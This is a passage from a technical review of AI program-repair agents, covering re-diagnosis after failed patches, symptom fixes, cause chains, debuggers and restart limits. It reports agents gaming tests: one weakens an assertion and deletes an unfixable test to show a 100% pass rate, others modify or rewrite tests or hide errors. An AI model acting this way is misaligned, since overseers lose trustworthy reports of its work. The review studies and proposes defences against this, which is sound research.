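| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 65 (81.2%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 52 | 52 (100%) |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 90 | 10 (11.1%) |

Agents using the two stronger models had usually seen a test pass before they failed, but those using the weakest model rarely had. The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper gives the size of Claude Code's group as 58 tasks in one place and 84 in another.

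"At least one passing test run" is also an easy criterion to meet. The agent might have run an old test that had nothing to do with the bug, or seen one test pass and another fail. Many of these patches probably didn't come from long editing loops either. When Lin and colleagues let the agents run tests freely, Claude Code made only one edit in 54% of all tasks, and Codex in 60.5%. The evidence supports the idea that a misleading pass can end a run, but it doesn't show that such passes become more common in later rounds.

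### Narrow test gates

The gap is also large for security bugs. *PatchBench* (2026) tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities. On average, 83.1% of their patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks when patches also had to pass further security and behaviour checks. Ranking the agents only by whether they stopped the original crash was also misleading. A repair loop that tested only for that crash would accept many patches that still needed work.

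Some of those patches are symptom fixes, but others may have fixed the crash properly and broken something else. The same ambiguity applies to PatchPilot's drop to 37.0% when Li and colleagues added the reproduction script as the only test alongside a majority vote among the candidate patches. The drop is only five issues out of 300, so it may be chance. Adding the project's existing tests gained 14 issues, which is better evidence that broader testing helps.

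Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, based on runs by five repair agents on SWE-bench Verified. The agents did well on simple fixes but struggled with bugs in a program's logic, often producing long patches that passed the tests without fixing the root cause. More tests for a bug made such patches harder to produce. Three of the agents repeatedly refine a single patch, while the other two generate several candidates. The agents also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refining one patch.

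### When the agent can edit the test

An agent that can change the test has an even easier way to make it pass. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes a system that writes and repairs tests for a large web application. A planner writes a test scenario, and another agent turns it into a script. If the script fails, a Self-Correction agent edits it and runs it again without returning to the planner. This is close to local patching, although the code under repair is the test.

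Lee examined 300 reports from the system, covering ten groups of related tests. Seven groups eventually passed, but two of them passed only because the agent weakened or deleted a test. In one, the agent replaced a check that a value was exactly 5 with one that accepts almost any value except zero or nothing. In the other, it deleted a test that it couldn't fix, and the report then showed a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests.

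Lee also recorded how many repair attempts each group needed, which is the closest thing here to a direct observation of drift. The five groups that passed properly needed 0, 1, 1, 4 and 6 attempts, and the two doubtful groups needed 5 and 7. None of the four groups that passed within four attempts was doubtful, compared with two of the three that took longer.

We would expect that pattern from drift, but seven groups are far too few to establish it, and Lee was the only person who labelled the outcomes. The longer runs may also have involved harder tests. The result transfers only partly to bug repair, because a test-repair agent has to edit tests as part of its job. A bug-repair system can prevent this shortcut by making the test gate read-only. That would have mattered in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where Claude Code sometimes modified test files.

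### Restoring a system without finding the fault

Agents can also make a system work again without understanding why it failed, and this is easiest to measure when researchers have planted the fault. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built simulated biological networks, each with 20 genes, three external signals and three visible traits. They introduced one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and observe the traits. It then had to name the fault before proposing an intervention to restore the healthy traits.

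Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty networks but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also restored all 20 but correctly diagnosed only 35%. All seven models in the study restored more networks than they correctly diagnosed.

An agent can restore the network without identifying the true fault, because a change further along the network can compensate for it. In one run, the agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments, still blamed G008, and then restored the network.

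Opus 4.6 followed all nine of its wrong diagnoses with a successful restoration. This resembles the weak-gate calculation, in which wrong diagnoses pass so easily that they leave the loop in the first round. But a diagnosis counted as correct only if the agent named both the faulty component and how it had failed, so some of the nine may have been partly right.

The experiment shows that a successful repair can be very weak evidence of a correct diagnosis. It doesn't test local patching, because the agent proposed its intervention after the diagnosis and had no series of failed repairs to work through. Faults in gene networks may also be easier to compensate for than software bugs.

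### Evidence against drift

The PracRepair experiments suggest the opposite. Cheng and colleagues counted both plausible and correct patches, so we can compare the share of plausible patches that were correct in versions with and without diagnosis. All figures are for GPT-3.5 on the same 391 bugs.

| Version of PracRepair | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 98 | 84 | 86% |
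| Refinement only | 113 | 105 | 93% |
| Refinement and diagnosis, without the prepared code context and traces | 126 | 115 | 91% |
| Full system | 167 | 139 | 83% |

The refinement-only version, which is the closest to local patching, had the highest share of correct patches. Adding refinement to direct prompting also reduced wrong patches from 14 to 8. If repeated patching mainly led to symptom fixes, we would expect that number to rise.

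The full system, which re-diagnoses after every failure, had 28 wrong patches. Re-diagnosis itself seems to explain little of the increase in wrong patches. Adding diagnosis to refinement produced 3 more wrong patches and 10 more correct ones. Then adding the code context and traces produced 17 more wrong patches and 24 more correct ones.

Selection may explain much of this too. The full system passed the tests on 54 more bugs than the refinement-only version, and those bugs were probably harder. A system that passes the tests only on easy bugs can have a high share of correct patches. The full system still fixed 34 more bugs correctly, so a developer might well prefer it if someone reviews the patches.

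The share of correct patches can also change when the routing stays the same. When Cheng and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, the full system's share fell from 83% to 76% on these bugs but rose from 82% to 86% on a second set of 438. A ten-point difference between versions is therefore not strong evidence that one way of handling failures is safer.

The results call for caution for two other reasons. Every version received the exact location of the fault, so the executor was already working in the right place and had less opportunity to patch a symptom elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues also judged whether a patch matched the developers' fix or behaved the same way, not whether it fixed the root cause, so some of the wrong patches may have been incomplete fixes in the right place.

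The experiment by Lin and colleagues also counts against the strongest version of the objection. If test feedback often led agents away from good fixes, telling them not to run tests should have improved their results. Instead, the two stronger agents together succeeded in 274 of 400 attempts without free use of tests and 279 with it. They solved 16 tasks only without it and 21 only with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

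Test feedback could still be harmful, since it may correct about as many slips as the symptom fixes it encourages and so leave the total almost unchanged. There is a small sign of harm on complicated bugs. On the 13 tasks whose reference fix changed at least four separate parts of the code, Claude Code solved 6 when told not to run tests and 3 when free to run them. Codex solved 8 either way.

### Successful fixes in unexpected places

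If symptom fixes tend to be in the wrong place, comparing the location of each patch with that of the developers' fix might reveal them. MemRepair does worse than OpenHands on this measure, even though its rule sends a persistent vulnerability back to the Locator. In 30 of MemRepair's 116 successful repairs (26%), the patch left out at least one file the developers had changed, compared with 12 of 77 (16%) for OpenHands and 15 of 72 (21%) for MemRepair without its memories.

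A patch's location alone can't establish that it is a symptom fix, so these figures don't necessarily count against re-diagnosis. A program can reject a dangerous input when it arrives or just before using it, and both may be sound. Liu and colleagues, who built MemRepair, inspected some of the mismatches and found repairs that they considered to behave the same way as the developers'. The measure also counts a patch as in the wrong place if it changes only two of the three files the developers changed.

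Measuring location by file can also miss symptom fixes, because a guard at the crashing line counts as correctly located if the true cause is in the same file. On the memory-safety benchmark, MemRepair's successful patches changed an average of 17 lines, compared with about 10 for the developers' patches, partly because MemRepair adds many guards that may be redundant. A redundant guard does little harm alongside a real repair, but the same guard on its own may be a symptom fix.

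Held-out tests could help tell these cases apart, but this experiment had none. MemRepair's Verifier and OpenHands's test tool both ran the exploit and existing tests that determined the final score. All 116 of MemRepair's successes are therefore plausible patches, and an unknown number are correct. A better check would be to attack each patch with a new exploit, as P2Patch does.

### What a direct comparison would need

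None of these experiments changes only the stage that receives a failed patch and then counts the symptom fixes. To do that, researchers could save each repair when the first patch fails and continue it in two copies, one where the executor keeps the original diagnosis and one where the planner investigates again. Both copies would need the same models, test output and number of further patches. Reviewers who didn't know which copy a patch came from could then use held-out tests to help judge whether it was a symptom fix. This labelling is feasible, since the raters in the Kumushi study did something similar.

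Comparing the two copies bug by bug would be important, because hard bugs take longer whatever the system does. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that, for each of 19 agents, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones. When they compared different agents on the same task, however, successful runs were slightly longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. The first result therefore came at least partly from agents taking more steps on harder tasks. A simple count of symptom fixes by round could be misleading for the same reason.

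The experiment should also record which bugs were misdiagnosed at first. If the chance of a passing symptom fix among those bugs stays the same from round to round, any drift toward symptom fixes comes from selection. If it rises, the executor is probably learning to satisfy the test, and changing what it can see might help.

### Hiding the test from the executor

One way to do this is to tell the executor that a test failed without showing it the test. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes iCAT-agent, which works this way. Its executor, the Patch Editor, changes the code while a separate Validator writes and runs tests. The Validator reports whether the tests passed and which statements may have contributed to a failure, but does not share the test code or the exact conditions they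 check.

The Validator can't see the Patch Editor's reasoning either. Chen and colleagues want this separation to prevent two mistakes they found in runs by another agent, SWE-agent. In one, the agent wrote a test with only the example from the bug report, then wrote a patch that worked for little else. In the other, it wrote a wrong patch first, then a test that checked the form of the database query the patch produced instead of the query's result.

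The Validator can revise its tests if they are incomplete or if patches keep failing. It is instructed to make the tests more thorough and not to weaken them to let a failing patch through. Lee's system had no such separation between the tests and the agent that had to pass them.

In the payments example, the Patch Editor would receive the result that the test of the monthly total had failed, but not the expected value of 300. This would make it harder to adjust the code until it produced the right number. The Patch Editor could still inspect the payments file, find that the last amount was missing and add the special case to the total. If the Validator tested only the total, that patch would pass. Even with the test hidden, the loop ends at the first patch that passes, and drift from selection can still occur.

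Hiding the test also makes some legitimate repairs harder. In the ChatRepair example, only the failing test showed how the program should write the null character. An executor without access to the test would have to get that detail from the planner or the Validator. The executor therefore loses some of the information that makes local patching quick.

iCAT-agent's overall results are good. With GPT-5.4, it resolved 67.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, 8.3 percentage points more than a simpler agent called mini-SWE-agent and 6.3 more than Claude Code, both using the same model. But iCAT-agent also checks the quality of each bug report, sends a separate agent to explore the code when the report is vague, and replaces a shared conversation with short messages. Those comparisons don't show how much of the gain, if any, comes from hiding the tests.

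## Whether a second diagnosis is better than the first

Sending a failed patch back to the planner helps only if the planner's next diagnosis is more likely to be right than the last. The improvement needed depends on how often the old diagnosis is wrong after a failure, which was 56% in the earlier example with invented numbers.

### The break-even condition

In that example, 61 of 100 first patches fail. The diagnosis is wrong for 34 of those bugs and right for the other 27. Diagnosing all 61 again is an improvement if fewer than 34 of the new diagnoses are wrong. We can't predict this from the planner's overall error rate of 40%, because bugs whose first patch failed are probably harder to diagnose.

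Re-diagnosis can correct a wrong diagnosis, but it can also abandon a right one. Suppose the planner corrects wrong diagnoses with probability *c* and abandons right ones with probability *a*. The number of wrong diagnoses afterwards is:

34(1 − *c*) + 27*a*

The number of wrong diagnoses falls below 34 only if *c*, the share of wrong diagnoses the planner corrects, is greater than (27/34)*a*, or about 0.79*a*, where *a* is the share of right diagnoses it abandons. A planner that always restates its first view has *c* = *a* = 0, so the extra investigation gains nothing. A planner that corrects 30% of the wrong diagnoses and abandons 20% of the right ones ends up wrong on about 29 of the 61 bugs, or 48%.

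| Situation | Old diagnosis wrong | Re-diagnosis helps if |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 56% | *c* > 0.79*a* |
| Two independent failures | 70% | *c* > 0.42*a* |
| Three independent failures | 82% | *c* > 0.22*a* |
| One failure, planner initially wrong 15% of the time | 25% | *c* > 3*a* |

A good planner has to be much more careful than a weak one about replacing its diagnosis after one failed patch. Most of its failed patches come from correct diagnoses, so it has many more chances to replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

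This condition is a minimum, because it leaves out the time the investigation takes. If a right diagnosis leads to a correct patch half the time, as in the earlier example, cutting the rate of wrong diagnoses from 56% to 48% raises the chance that the next patch is correct from 22% to 26%. The executor might have improved its chances as much by using that time to try more edits.

### Why a planner may repeat itself

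Agents seem to hold on to their first theory. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reports of 120 real failures in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The agents had to name the blocks of code that caused each failure, but not write a patch. GPT-6 Astra did best, finding 86.1% of the right files and 72.6% of the right blocks. The researchers read the agents' traces and concluded that agents often settle early on a plausible explanation and rarely recover if their first search misses the cause.

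Simply asking again may not change the diagnosis much. Each agent attempted every failure three times. For one of the leading configurations, the share of correct blocks it found varied by more than 20 percentage points in only 19% of cases. The diagnosis may still have changed in some of the other 81%, since two different wrong diagnoses can get the same score.

The researchers also gave these diagnoses to a repair agent in a small pilot. The agent edited the right block in 50.0% of attempts with a good diagnosis, 11.1% with none and 0% with a poor one. A poor diagnosis may therefore be worse than none, but the pilot covered only six bugs.

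A second diagnosis is more likely to be correct if something has changed since the first. The planner may have new evidence from the running program or a record of what failed. The system could also use a stronger model, or give the bug to a reviewer who isn't committed to the first diagnosis.

### A second agent as reviewer

Liu and colleagues, who classified 342 failures on SWE-bench Verified, also tested a reviewer of this kind. In their Expert-Executor system, an Execution Agent does the work of both planner and executor. It investigates the bug, proposes a fix, writes it and runs tests. An Expert Agent reviews that work, using a prompt that names and explains each type of failure in their classification.

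The Execution Agent must consult the Expert on its understanding of the problem before exploring the repository, and on its proposed solution before writing a fix. It must also ask for help if it gets stuck. The Expert also reads the session history every 25 steps and intervenes if it finds a bad strategy or a lack of progress. Runs were limited to 40 steps, so each had at most one of these scheduled reviews.

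The researchers ran both agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 108 issues that OpenHands, the agent they had built the system on, had failed to resolve with the same model. The new system resolved 24 of them (22.2%), including 16 of medium difficulty and one hard issue. The most common mistakes it overcame were misreading the output of a reproduction script (6 issues), hiding an error instead of fixing its cause (5) and faulty control flow (5). Hiding an error is a symptom fix, so the experiment offers some direct evidence that a reviewer can prevent such fixes.

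It offers less evidence about re-diagnosis after a failed patch, since much of the Expert's advice comes before the first edit. In one Django task, the Execution Agent had to pass security settings to PostgreSQL's command-line client and planned to use command-line arguments. The Expert pointed out that the client reads those settings from environment variables, and the agent changed its plan before writing any code. The agent had already understood the task correctly, so it needed a better plan rather than a new diagnosis.

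### Whether another run would have done as well

Extra computation could explain part or possibly all of the gain. OpenHands had failed on the 108 issues in a single recorded run, and agents often succeed on a second try by chance. The researchers did not rerun OpenHands with the same model, which would have shown how many of the 24 issues needed the Expert.

Results from Smytzek and colleagues suggest that a rerun can have a large effect. They ran mini-SWE-agent three times on the same 300 issues with the same inputs and the open-weight model Qwen3.5. The runs resolved 196, 198 and 201 issues, but the outcomes of two runs differed on as many as 73. Because the totals are close, each of those two runs must have resolved about half of the 73, all of which the other run failed. That is roughly a third of the issues a single run failed, a larger share than the Expert-Executor system recovered.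 Runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 were more consistent, differing on 12 to 29 issues, so a rerun would have resolved at most about 15 of the issues the first run failed.

The best evidence that the Expert helped is that OpenHands with a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, resolved only 7 of the 108 issues. That was also a fresh run, and the stronger model should have made it more successful than a rerun with the original model. But one run with a different model can't replace that rerun.

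The test also favoured the Expert, because the Expert's prompt described mistakes the researchers had found in a sample that included these same issues. We expect it to do somewhat worse on new issues. Because the test included only earlier failures, it also can't show how often the Expert would have led the Execution Agent to abandon a repair that would have worked.

### Diagnoses computed without a language model

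Smytzek and colleagues try to improve the diagnosis with better evidence. Their system, FORECAST, compares passing and failing test runs and needs no language model:

1. It runs the failing tests, along with passing tests that use some of the same code. It records which branches the program takes, how values compare, where variables are set and used, and which functions are called.
2. It merges the runs into one tree of function calls. At each function that both passing and failing runs reach, it picks the recorded fact that best separates them.
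3. It adds any calls that only failing runs make.
4. It drops weak and redundant facts, keeps up to ten, puts them in order of execution and appends them to the bug report.

The result is a cause chain. To measure how well a fact separates the runs, FORECAST uses the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*tp* × *tn* − *fp* × *fn*) / √((*tp* + *fp*)(*tp* + *fn*)(*tn* + *fp*)(*tn* + *fn*))

Here *tp* and *fp* are the numbers of failing and passing observations in which the fact holds, and *fn* and *tn* are the numbers of failing and passing observations in which it doesn't. If a fact holds in the only failing observation and in one of four passing ones, its score is 3/√24, or about 0.61. The score would be 1 if the fact held in no passing observations. FORECAST normally drops facts that score below 0.6.

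In the payments example, suppose the files in some passing tests end in a newline. The cause chain could then include a difference in the last piece of text, which is empty in those runs but not in the failing one. This would direct the planner to the file reader before the executor had touched the summing loop.

FORECAST does not check that each fact in a cause chain causes the next, so a chain is evidence for a diagnosis rather than a complete diagnosis. Only 55% of the chains named a file that the developers changed. The researchers gave the chains to five agents, each run with two models, on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite.

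| Agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with chain | Qwen3.5 alone | Qwen3.5 with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 168 | 201 | 121 | 196 |
| SWE-agent | 160 | 214 | 69 | 163 |
| AutoCodeRover | 179 | 210 | 133 | 193 |
| RepairAgent | 133 | 268 | 50 | 170 |
| Agentless | 87 | 170 | 95 | 120 |
| All attempts | 48.5% | 70.9% | 31.2% | 56.1% |

With the chain, every agent improved on both models, by more than run-to-run variation would explain. Qwen3.5 with the chain also did better overall than Claude Haiku 4.5 without it, so good evidence can help more than switching to a stronger model.

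One concern is that FORECAST built the chains from the same developer tests that decided whether an issue counted as resolved. Three of the agents had no other access to those tests. But RepairAgent could run them with or without the chain, and it improved the most. One of the researchers compared 100 of the successful patches with the developers' fixes and judged 88 correct. The other 12 passed the tests but missed part of what the developers intended.

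In tests with Qwen3.5, the researchers then varied the information mini-SWE-agent received. The figures for no extra information and for the full chain are averages of three runs.

| Added to the bug report | Issues resolved out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 |
| Cause chain from another issue in the same project | 119 |
| Only the code locations from the right chain | 125 |
| Failing tests and their output | 150 |
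| The right chain in random order | 150 |
| The right chain | 198 |
| The right chain and the test output | 234 |

The chain from another issue did no measurable harm, perhaps because the agent could tell it was irrelevant. A planner's second diagnosis is more likely to be plausible but wrong, and Smytzek and colleagues did not test a related but misleading chain.

### What a new chain after every failure would cost

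Computing a cause chain took a median of 40 minutes of machine time, and more than three hours for 21 issues. With the chains, the agents used 60% fewer tokens per resolved issue with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 50% fewer with Qwen3.5. The model cost per resolved issue with Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from $0.85 to $0.49. These savings don't account for the machine time needed to compute the chains.

The researchers computed each chain once, before any repair, and reused it for all ten combinations of agent and model. A repair loop can also reuse a chain if it undoes each failed patch, because the chain still describes the original program. After the first failure, however, the planner would reread the same chain with no new evidence to correct its first interpretation.

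If the loop keeps the failed patch, it needs a new chain for the changed program. At the median time, three failures would add two hours. A trace diff shows more directly what the edit changed.

It may be better to compute the chain only after the first patch fails. Easy bugs would then be fixed without the 40-minute wait, and the planner would have new evidence for its second diagnosis. No one has tested this. Computing the chain at the start should improve the first diagnosis, but it would also leave fewer mistakes to correct later, which moves the planner toward the last row of the break-even table.

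### Giving the agent a debugger

A debugger lets a planner collect evidence about one question, which can be quicker than tracing many tests. *Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which the main repair agent sends a separate debugging agent questions, such as what value a variable has at a certain line. The debugging agent runs a failing test, pauses the program to inspect it, and returns an answer with the values it observed. It cannot edit files and has at most 25 steps per question.

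One of their examples is a bug in Faker, a Python library that generates test data. A request for a random time up to a week ago crashed because one part of the code used 1 January 1970 as the current time, and subtracting a week gave a negative number. An agent without the debugger added print statements, failed to find the cause, and eventually rewrote the test and submitted a wrong fix. The debugging agent stepped through the code and saw the 1970 date come back from the function that should have returned the current time.

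Garg and Huang tested the system on 186 Java bugs. In one version, the main agent could choose whether to use the debugging agent. In another, it couldn't edit any file until it had used the debugging agent.

| Model | No debugger | Debugging agent optional | Debugging agent required before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.2% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 78.0% | 85.5% |

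The requirement mattered because the models often did not use the debugger when it was optional. On 400 Python issues without the requirement, GPT-5 used the debugger in 61.4% of cases, and its resolution rate rose from 31.2% to 36.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it in only 8.1% of cases, and its rate barely improved, from 39.6% to 40.4%.

Extra computation may explain GPT-5's gain on the Java bugs, since its total token use nearly tripled. That explanation is less likely for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gained almost ten points with about 13% more tokens. The way an agent uses a debugger also affects how much computation it uses. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* argues that stepping through code line by line uses up an agent's budget, and proposes an interface that shows the trace of a whole function at once.

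As with the Expert, most of this evidence concerns the first diagnosis. Debug2Fix requires an investigation before the first edit but not after a failed one. In a sample of 50 runs with GPT-5, only 5.1% of the main agent's questions were about whether a fix had worked.

Better evidence also didn't always lead to a correct patch. Garg and Huang examined 50 failed Java repairs. In 17, the debugging agent answered correctly but the main agent still wrote a wrong or incomplete fix. In another 18, the debugger couldn't start, often because the project didn't build. A failed patch that breaks the build would cause the same problem, so a repair loop may have to undo the patch before investigating.

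### What to hand back to the planner

A planner told only that "the test failed" has little basis for changing its diagnosis. A useful report back to the planner has four parts, which the payments example illustrates.

| Part of the hand-back | After the edit to the summing loop |
|---|---|
| The failed diff | The old and new versions of the loop |
| The observed change in behaviour | None: the loop still adds two amounts and the total is still 200 |
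| The prediction that failed | The corrected loop would add three amounts |
| The alternatives still open | The reader loses a row, or a later step skips one |

The diff lets the planner check whether the executor followed the plan, or changed anything at all. The evidence for returning it to the planner is indirect, because none of the experiments cited here removed only the diff. *CausalRepair* (2026) reports that correct fixes fell from 313 to 255 when the system could no longer revise failed patches using test feedback, but that change also removed the extra attempts. A record of earlier diffs probably helps too, since RepairAgent did much worse when it could not keep what it had learned, and MemRepair did much better with its memory of past repairs.

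The observed change in behaviour has the best support. Mini-SWE-agent did much better with a cause chain than with test output alone, and better still with both. But those chains came from comparing passing and failing runs of the unpatched program, so the result doesn't directly show the value of comparing runs before and after a patch. PracRepair makes that comparison after every failure, but Cheng and colleagues did not test the comparison's effect separately.

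A planner can use a failed prediction to work out which part of its theory to give up. If it expected a loop to receive three rows and the loop received two, the fault must lie earlier in the program. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that requires the agent, before its first edit, to predict which inputs should fail and which should pass, run them, and revise its hypothesis if the results differ. None of the experiments tested the effect of returning a failed prediction to the planner.

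If a patch based on the most likely diagnosis failed, a planner with a list of alternatives could try another diagnosis without starting over. *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (2026) describes a system that could supply such a list. It writes a hypothesis for each suspicious piece of code, gives each one a confidence score and assigns a separate agent to investigate it.

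Systems differ in how strongly they push the planner toward an alternative diagnosis. ASAD (Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati, 2026) has its main agent propose a strategy that differs from its earlier ones. This prevents the agent from restating a wrong diagnosis, but it could also make it abandon a right one after a bad edit. RESKILL's prompt allows a new explanation only when the failed retest supports it. ASAD's instruction probably raises both *c* and *a* in the break-even condition, while RESKILL's should keep *a* low. Deng and colleagues got mixed results from listing explanations, but they were repairing written instructions, so the value of the list in bug repair is still untested.

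## When to stop patching locally, and what else to do

Most repair systems allow some local patching and then try a different approach, so they need a limit on local attempts. MemRepair and PracRepair use three rounds and InspectCoder allows five patches, but the right number depends on how reliable the first diagnosis is and on what the system does after reaching the limit.

Some programmers also limit their coding agents to three failed fixes. *Systematic Debugging*, a set of written instructions from the superpowers repository listed on skills.sh, requires a root-cause investigation before every fix, so it does not permit local patching even before the third failure. After three failed fixes, the agent must stop and question the program's architecture, because repeated failures may come from a flaw in the design. In the payments example, the agent might ask why two functions depend on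 a reader that silently drops rows.

### A limit from the odds of a wrong diagnosis

One way to set a limit on local patching is to calculate the chance that the next edit is correct or is a symptom fix that passes. This can be done with the probabilities from the earlier example, which uses invented numbers and assumes the first diagnosis is wrong 40% of the time.

| Failed patches so far | Diagnosis is wrong | Next edit is correct | Next edit is a passing symptom fix |
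|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 56% | 22% | 11% |
| 2 | 70% | 15% | 12% |
| 3 | 82% | 9% | 13% |
| 4 | 89% | 5% | 14% |

After three failures, another edit is more likely to produce a patch that passes the tests but fixes only the symptom than a correct patch. With these numbers, that happens once the diagnosis is more than 75% likely to be wrong. If the planner's initial diagnosis is wrong only 15% of the time, it takes five failures to reach that point.

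The calculation again assumes independent attempts, and a patch that doesn't compile should not count as one of the three.

### How quickly repeated debugging stops working

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to derive a limit from measurements. They tested 18 language models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. Each model wrote a solution and then had up to five chances to correct it. They fitted an exponential curve to the results:

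E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

Here E(t) is the effectiveness of debugging attempt *t*, E₀ is the initial effectiveness, and λ is the rate of decay. The intervention point is the number of attempts after which effectiveness has fallen by θ percent:

t_θ = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

The result is rounded up to a whole number. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, λ is 0.97, so the model's effectiveness halves after 0.69/0.97, or about 0.7 attempts, which rounds up to 1. It falls by 80% after 1.61/0.97, or about 1.7 attempts, which rounds up to 2.

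The curve fitted 13 of the 18 models very well, and those models lost 80% of their effectiveness within two to four attempts. It fitted three models poorly, including GPT-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 93.9% of the problems on the first attempt and the rest so quickly that there were too few points to fit a curve. A close fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because each curve has two adjustable parameters and is fitted to only a handful of points.

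The decay can occur even if a model doesn't get worse at debugging, because the model tends to fix the easier programs first. Suppose that at each attempt, it has a 60% chance of fixing each program in the easier half of a set and a 5% chance of fixing each one in the harder half. On average, the first attempt fixes 33% of the programs, and the next three fix 21%, 13% and 9% of those that remain.

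A second study, *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (Adnan, Xu and Kuhn, 2025), reports the same kind of decay in PyCapsule, a system that writes short Python programs and corrects them from error messages. According to the study, GPT-4 had lost all its debugging effectiveness by the third attempt and GPT-3.5 by the fourth, while Qwen2.5-Coder kept some until the fifth. PyCapsule therefore stops after five corrections.

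The two studies share two authors and a method, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. But it suggests that the decay can happen without a long conversation, because PyCapsule shows the model only the problem, its last attempt and the error. Adnan and Kuhn also cite results from LDB, another group's debugging system, in which attempts 6 to 20 added only 2.4% in total.

These results all concern short programs, where the fault is never far from the code the model is editing. An attempt on a full repository can include a long investigation, so there is little reason to expect the same λ. PracRepair's results on larger Java projects don't decay smoothly, since its third refinement round added more correct fixes than either of the first two. To use the formula, a team would have to fit it to its own system and bugs.

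### Starting again from the bug report

A system that reaches its limit can start fresh, discarding both the failed patches and the diagnosis behind them. Adnan and Kuhn tested this on nine models by clearing the conversation at the intervention point and keeping only the original problem. Each model still had six attempts in total, including the first.

| Model | No fresh start | Fresh start at 50% decay | Fresh start at 80% decay |
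|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2% | 95.1% | 94.5% |

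The average gain was 4.0 percentage points with the earlier restart and 3.5 with the later one. Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer problem with the earlier restart, although the paper's text reports that every model improved. Restarting did not need more computation, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's token use fell from about 108,000 to 89,000.

If the decay came only from easy problems leaving the loop, a fresh start would work no better than another correction. The gains therefore suggest that the failed code was holding some models back. They don't show that the formula picks the best moment to restart, because Adnan and Kuhn did not test restarts at other times. Llama 3.1 did almost equally well whether it restarted after one attempt or two.

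Fresh starts on repositories help only if a new run often goes differently. In the results already described, a second run of mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 could resolve about a third of the first run's failures. Gemini 3 Pro, however, failed mostly the same tasks in every run, so a fresh start would rarely have helped.

A fresh start also discards the record of what has already failed, so the next planner may rule out the same causes again or settle on the same wrong one.

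### Patching several locations at once

*PhoenixRepair* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django bug for which an agent chose the same wrong file in five parallel runs. Restarting the agent didn't help it find the right place, but it wrote a correct patch when the researchers required it to edit the correct location.

Their system, PhoenixRepair, makes the agent consider different locations:

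1. The agent looks for the fault five times. Each time, it sees the locations it has already suggested and looks for alternatives. The system then removes duplicates.
2. If more than four locations remain, the system adds two more from a tool that follows dependencies between files.
3. The agent writes one patch for each location.
4. The system ranks the patches by how many existing tests still pass and by a model's rating of the new tests written for each patch. It keeps the better half.
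5. The agent studies the failed attempts at the remaining locations and patches them again. This continues until one location is left, where the agent writes a final patch using the lessons from earlier attempts.

If the search finds four distinct locations, the agent writes patches in rounds of four, two and one, for a total of seven. If it finds only one location, the agent writes three patches there in parallel, then a final one.

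PhoenixRepair extends SWE-agent. With each of five models, it resolved 19 to 25 more of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified than SWE-agent did. The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, using DeepSeek-V3.2.

| System | Issues resolved out of 500 |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 347 |
| PhoenixRepair with one location | 361 |
| PhoenixRepair without repeated refinement | 357 |
| Full PhoenixRepair | 372 |

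Searching several locations added 11 solved issues, and refining the patches added 15. A bug in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows why a patch may need refinement even when its location is right. Pylint was checking files in directories the user had told it to ignore. The first patch filtered out ignored subdirectories but did not check whether the starting directory was itself ignored. The next patch, at the same location, added that check. Abandoning the location after one failure would have discarded a nearly complete fix.

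PhoenixRepair cost $0.154 per task, 1.85 times as much as SWE-agent. Jiang and colleagues did not compare it with running SWE-agent twice and choosing the better patch, which would have cost about the same. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra attempts.

The system also spends resources on the extra locations before it is clear whether the first diagnosis will fail. Starting with one location and trying several only after a failed patch might use fewer resources, but the experiments did not include that version.

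### Choosing by how much of the plan is broken

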